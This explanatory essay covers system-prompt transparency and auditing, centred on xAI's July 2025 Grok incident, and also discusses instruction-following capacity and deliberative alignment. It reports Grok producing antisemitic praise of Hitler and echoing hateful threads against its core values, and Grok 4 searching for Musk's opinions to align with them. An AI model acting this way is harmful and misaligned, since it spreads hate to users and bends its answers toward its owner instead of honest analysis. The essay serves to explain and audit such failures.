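Employees had been able to get around xAI's existing review process. The company promised to prevent this and, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), promised round-the-clock monitoring. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, where people can compare successive versions of a file.

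### Two sets of instructions in July 2025

Over the weekend of July 4, xAI updated Grok's published prompt with instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that users soon complained Grok had moved to the right.

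On Tuesday, July 8, Grok praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic stereotypes and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked this behaviour to the weekend's changes and reported that, on the same day, xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims.

A few days later, xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to other software began adding outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. They remained active for 16 hours, until xAI turned off Grok's replies on X.

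To find the cause, engineers experimented with removing parts of the instructions, which amounts to a rule-edit test. They blamed three instructions: not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. xAI said that, as a result, Grok sometimes ignored its core values and echoed the hateful posts in a thread.

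xAI (2025) says it normally tests Grok's prompt together with the model before a release. In this case, other software changed the prompt, so Grok received instructions that xAI had not intended. Engineers deleted the extra instructions and tested Grok on simulations of the threads that had triggered the offensive replies. They didn't have to retrain the model, and the fault had not affected other services that used it.

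### What a published prompt leaves out

A public, versioned prompt lets an outsider see which instructions a company added or removed, and when. In July, anyone could find the weekend's changes. But Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the published history does not include the line about offending people, which xAI blamed. xAI updated the public files by hand, so they may not have matched the prompt Grok received.

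Someone who relied on the public files would therefore probably have blamed the wrong line, or at least missed part of the cause. The timing partly supports xAI's explanation, since the new public lines were in place before July 8 and the worst posts came after the hidden instructions became active. But xAI doesn't mention the public lines in its statement, so it is unclear whether they contributed. To find out, an auditor would have to remove each set of instructions separately, using the complete prompt and the same version of the model.

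Even a complete prompt wouldn't explain behaviour that comes from the weights. In February 2025, xAI removed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. In tests that April, Grok still didn't repeat its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggests that xAI may have used other controls, such as fine-tuning.

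The next model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. AiNews reports that one observer found no instruction to do this in the system prompt, and that replacing the word "conflict" with "situation" in a question made the references to Musk's views disappear. xAI said the model could identify xAI as its developer and searched for the company's or Musk's views to align with them. The fix, however, was visible in the published prompt, as a new line instructing Grok to base its responses on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

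Anthropic also publishes the system prompts for its Claude chatbots, in an archive that goes back to July 2024. Willison (2026) used this archive to compare the prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The model changed at the same time as the prompt, so the comparison can't show whether the model or the prompt caused a difference in Claude's replies. An auditor who can choose the prompt could separate the effects by running both models with both prompts. For example, if Opus 4.7 gives shorter answers than Opus 4.6 with either prompt, the new weights are the likely cause.

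### How many instructions can a model follow?

Prompts also become less reliable as they get longer. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) measured this by giving GPT-4o mini lists of rules, each telling it to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The rules were independent, and a program could check every replacement. Across more than 640,000 checks, the model could follow about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word needed replacing, that limit fell to 18 or 19.

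If a reply requires 37 replacements and errors are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is 0.95³⁷, or about 15%. Newer models can probably handle more rules than GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, and few real conversations require every rule in a prompt. But real instructions are often vaguer than word replacements and may conflict.

In the July incident, Grok was supposed to follow its core values but was also instructed to match the tone of the conversation, and in hateful threads it couldn't do both. A programmer can specify in code that one rule always overrides another, as with Catala's exceptions for tax law. A developer can write the same priority into a prompt, but the model may not follow it every time.

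Developers sometimes need several attempts to find wording that works. When people asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. In July 2025, xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity and to avoid searching in such cases. Willison (2025) notes that the company later added the words "even when asked" to the instruction.

### Training a written policy into the model

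Some developers write a policy in plain language and train the model to apply it, so it doesn't need the text during a conversation. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced this method for the company's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. **Deliberative alignment** teaches a model the text of a safety policy and trains it to reason about the relevant parts before it replies.

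1. A capable model receives a user's request together with the relevant policy, and writes its reasoning and an answer. The policy might tell it to refuse requests for instructions on picking locks, for example.
2. The model in training learns to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that it can be the same model that wrote the examples or a weaker one.
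3. The model then goes through reinforcement learning. BlueDot Impact explains that another model scores its responses against the written policy, and these scores serve as the reward.

*STAR-1* (2025) applies the first two steps with a dataset of only about 1,000 examples. It divides safety into eight categories and writes a policy for each, with an objective and rules for responding. A program assigns each request to one or more categories and sends it, with the matching policies, to the model DeepSeek-R1, which writes the reasoning and the answer.

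Suppose the company now decides to allow lock-picking instructions for people who are locked out of their own homes. Editing the policy document doesn't change the trained model. Developers have to generate new reasoning and answers for the affected requests, retrain the model and check whether it still handles other requests correctly. The model that writes the examples can apply the revised policy, so people don't need to relabel every example by hand. Retraining can still cause negative flips, including in categories whose policies haven't changed.

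The company could put the new exception in the system prompt until the retrained model is ready. This instruction would conflict with the model's training, so developers would need to test whether the model follows the exception and still refuses other lock-picking requests. A classifier that receives the policy with each post doesn't need retraining when the policy changes, though it too may not follow every edit. A coded check on an agent's actions applies a new rule exactly as written.

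A rule-edit test also takes much more work with deliberative alignment. An auditor can't delete the lock-picking rule from the policy and ask the same question again, because the policy is no longer part of the model's input. The developer would have to train a second model without the rule and compare its answers with the first model's. After a policy change, the written reasoning may cite the old version until the developer retrains the model.
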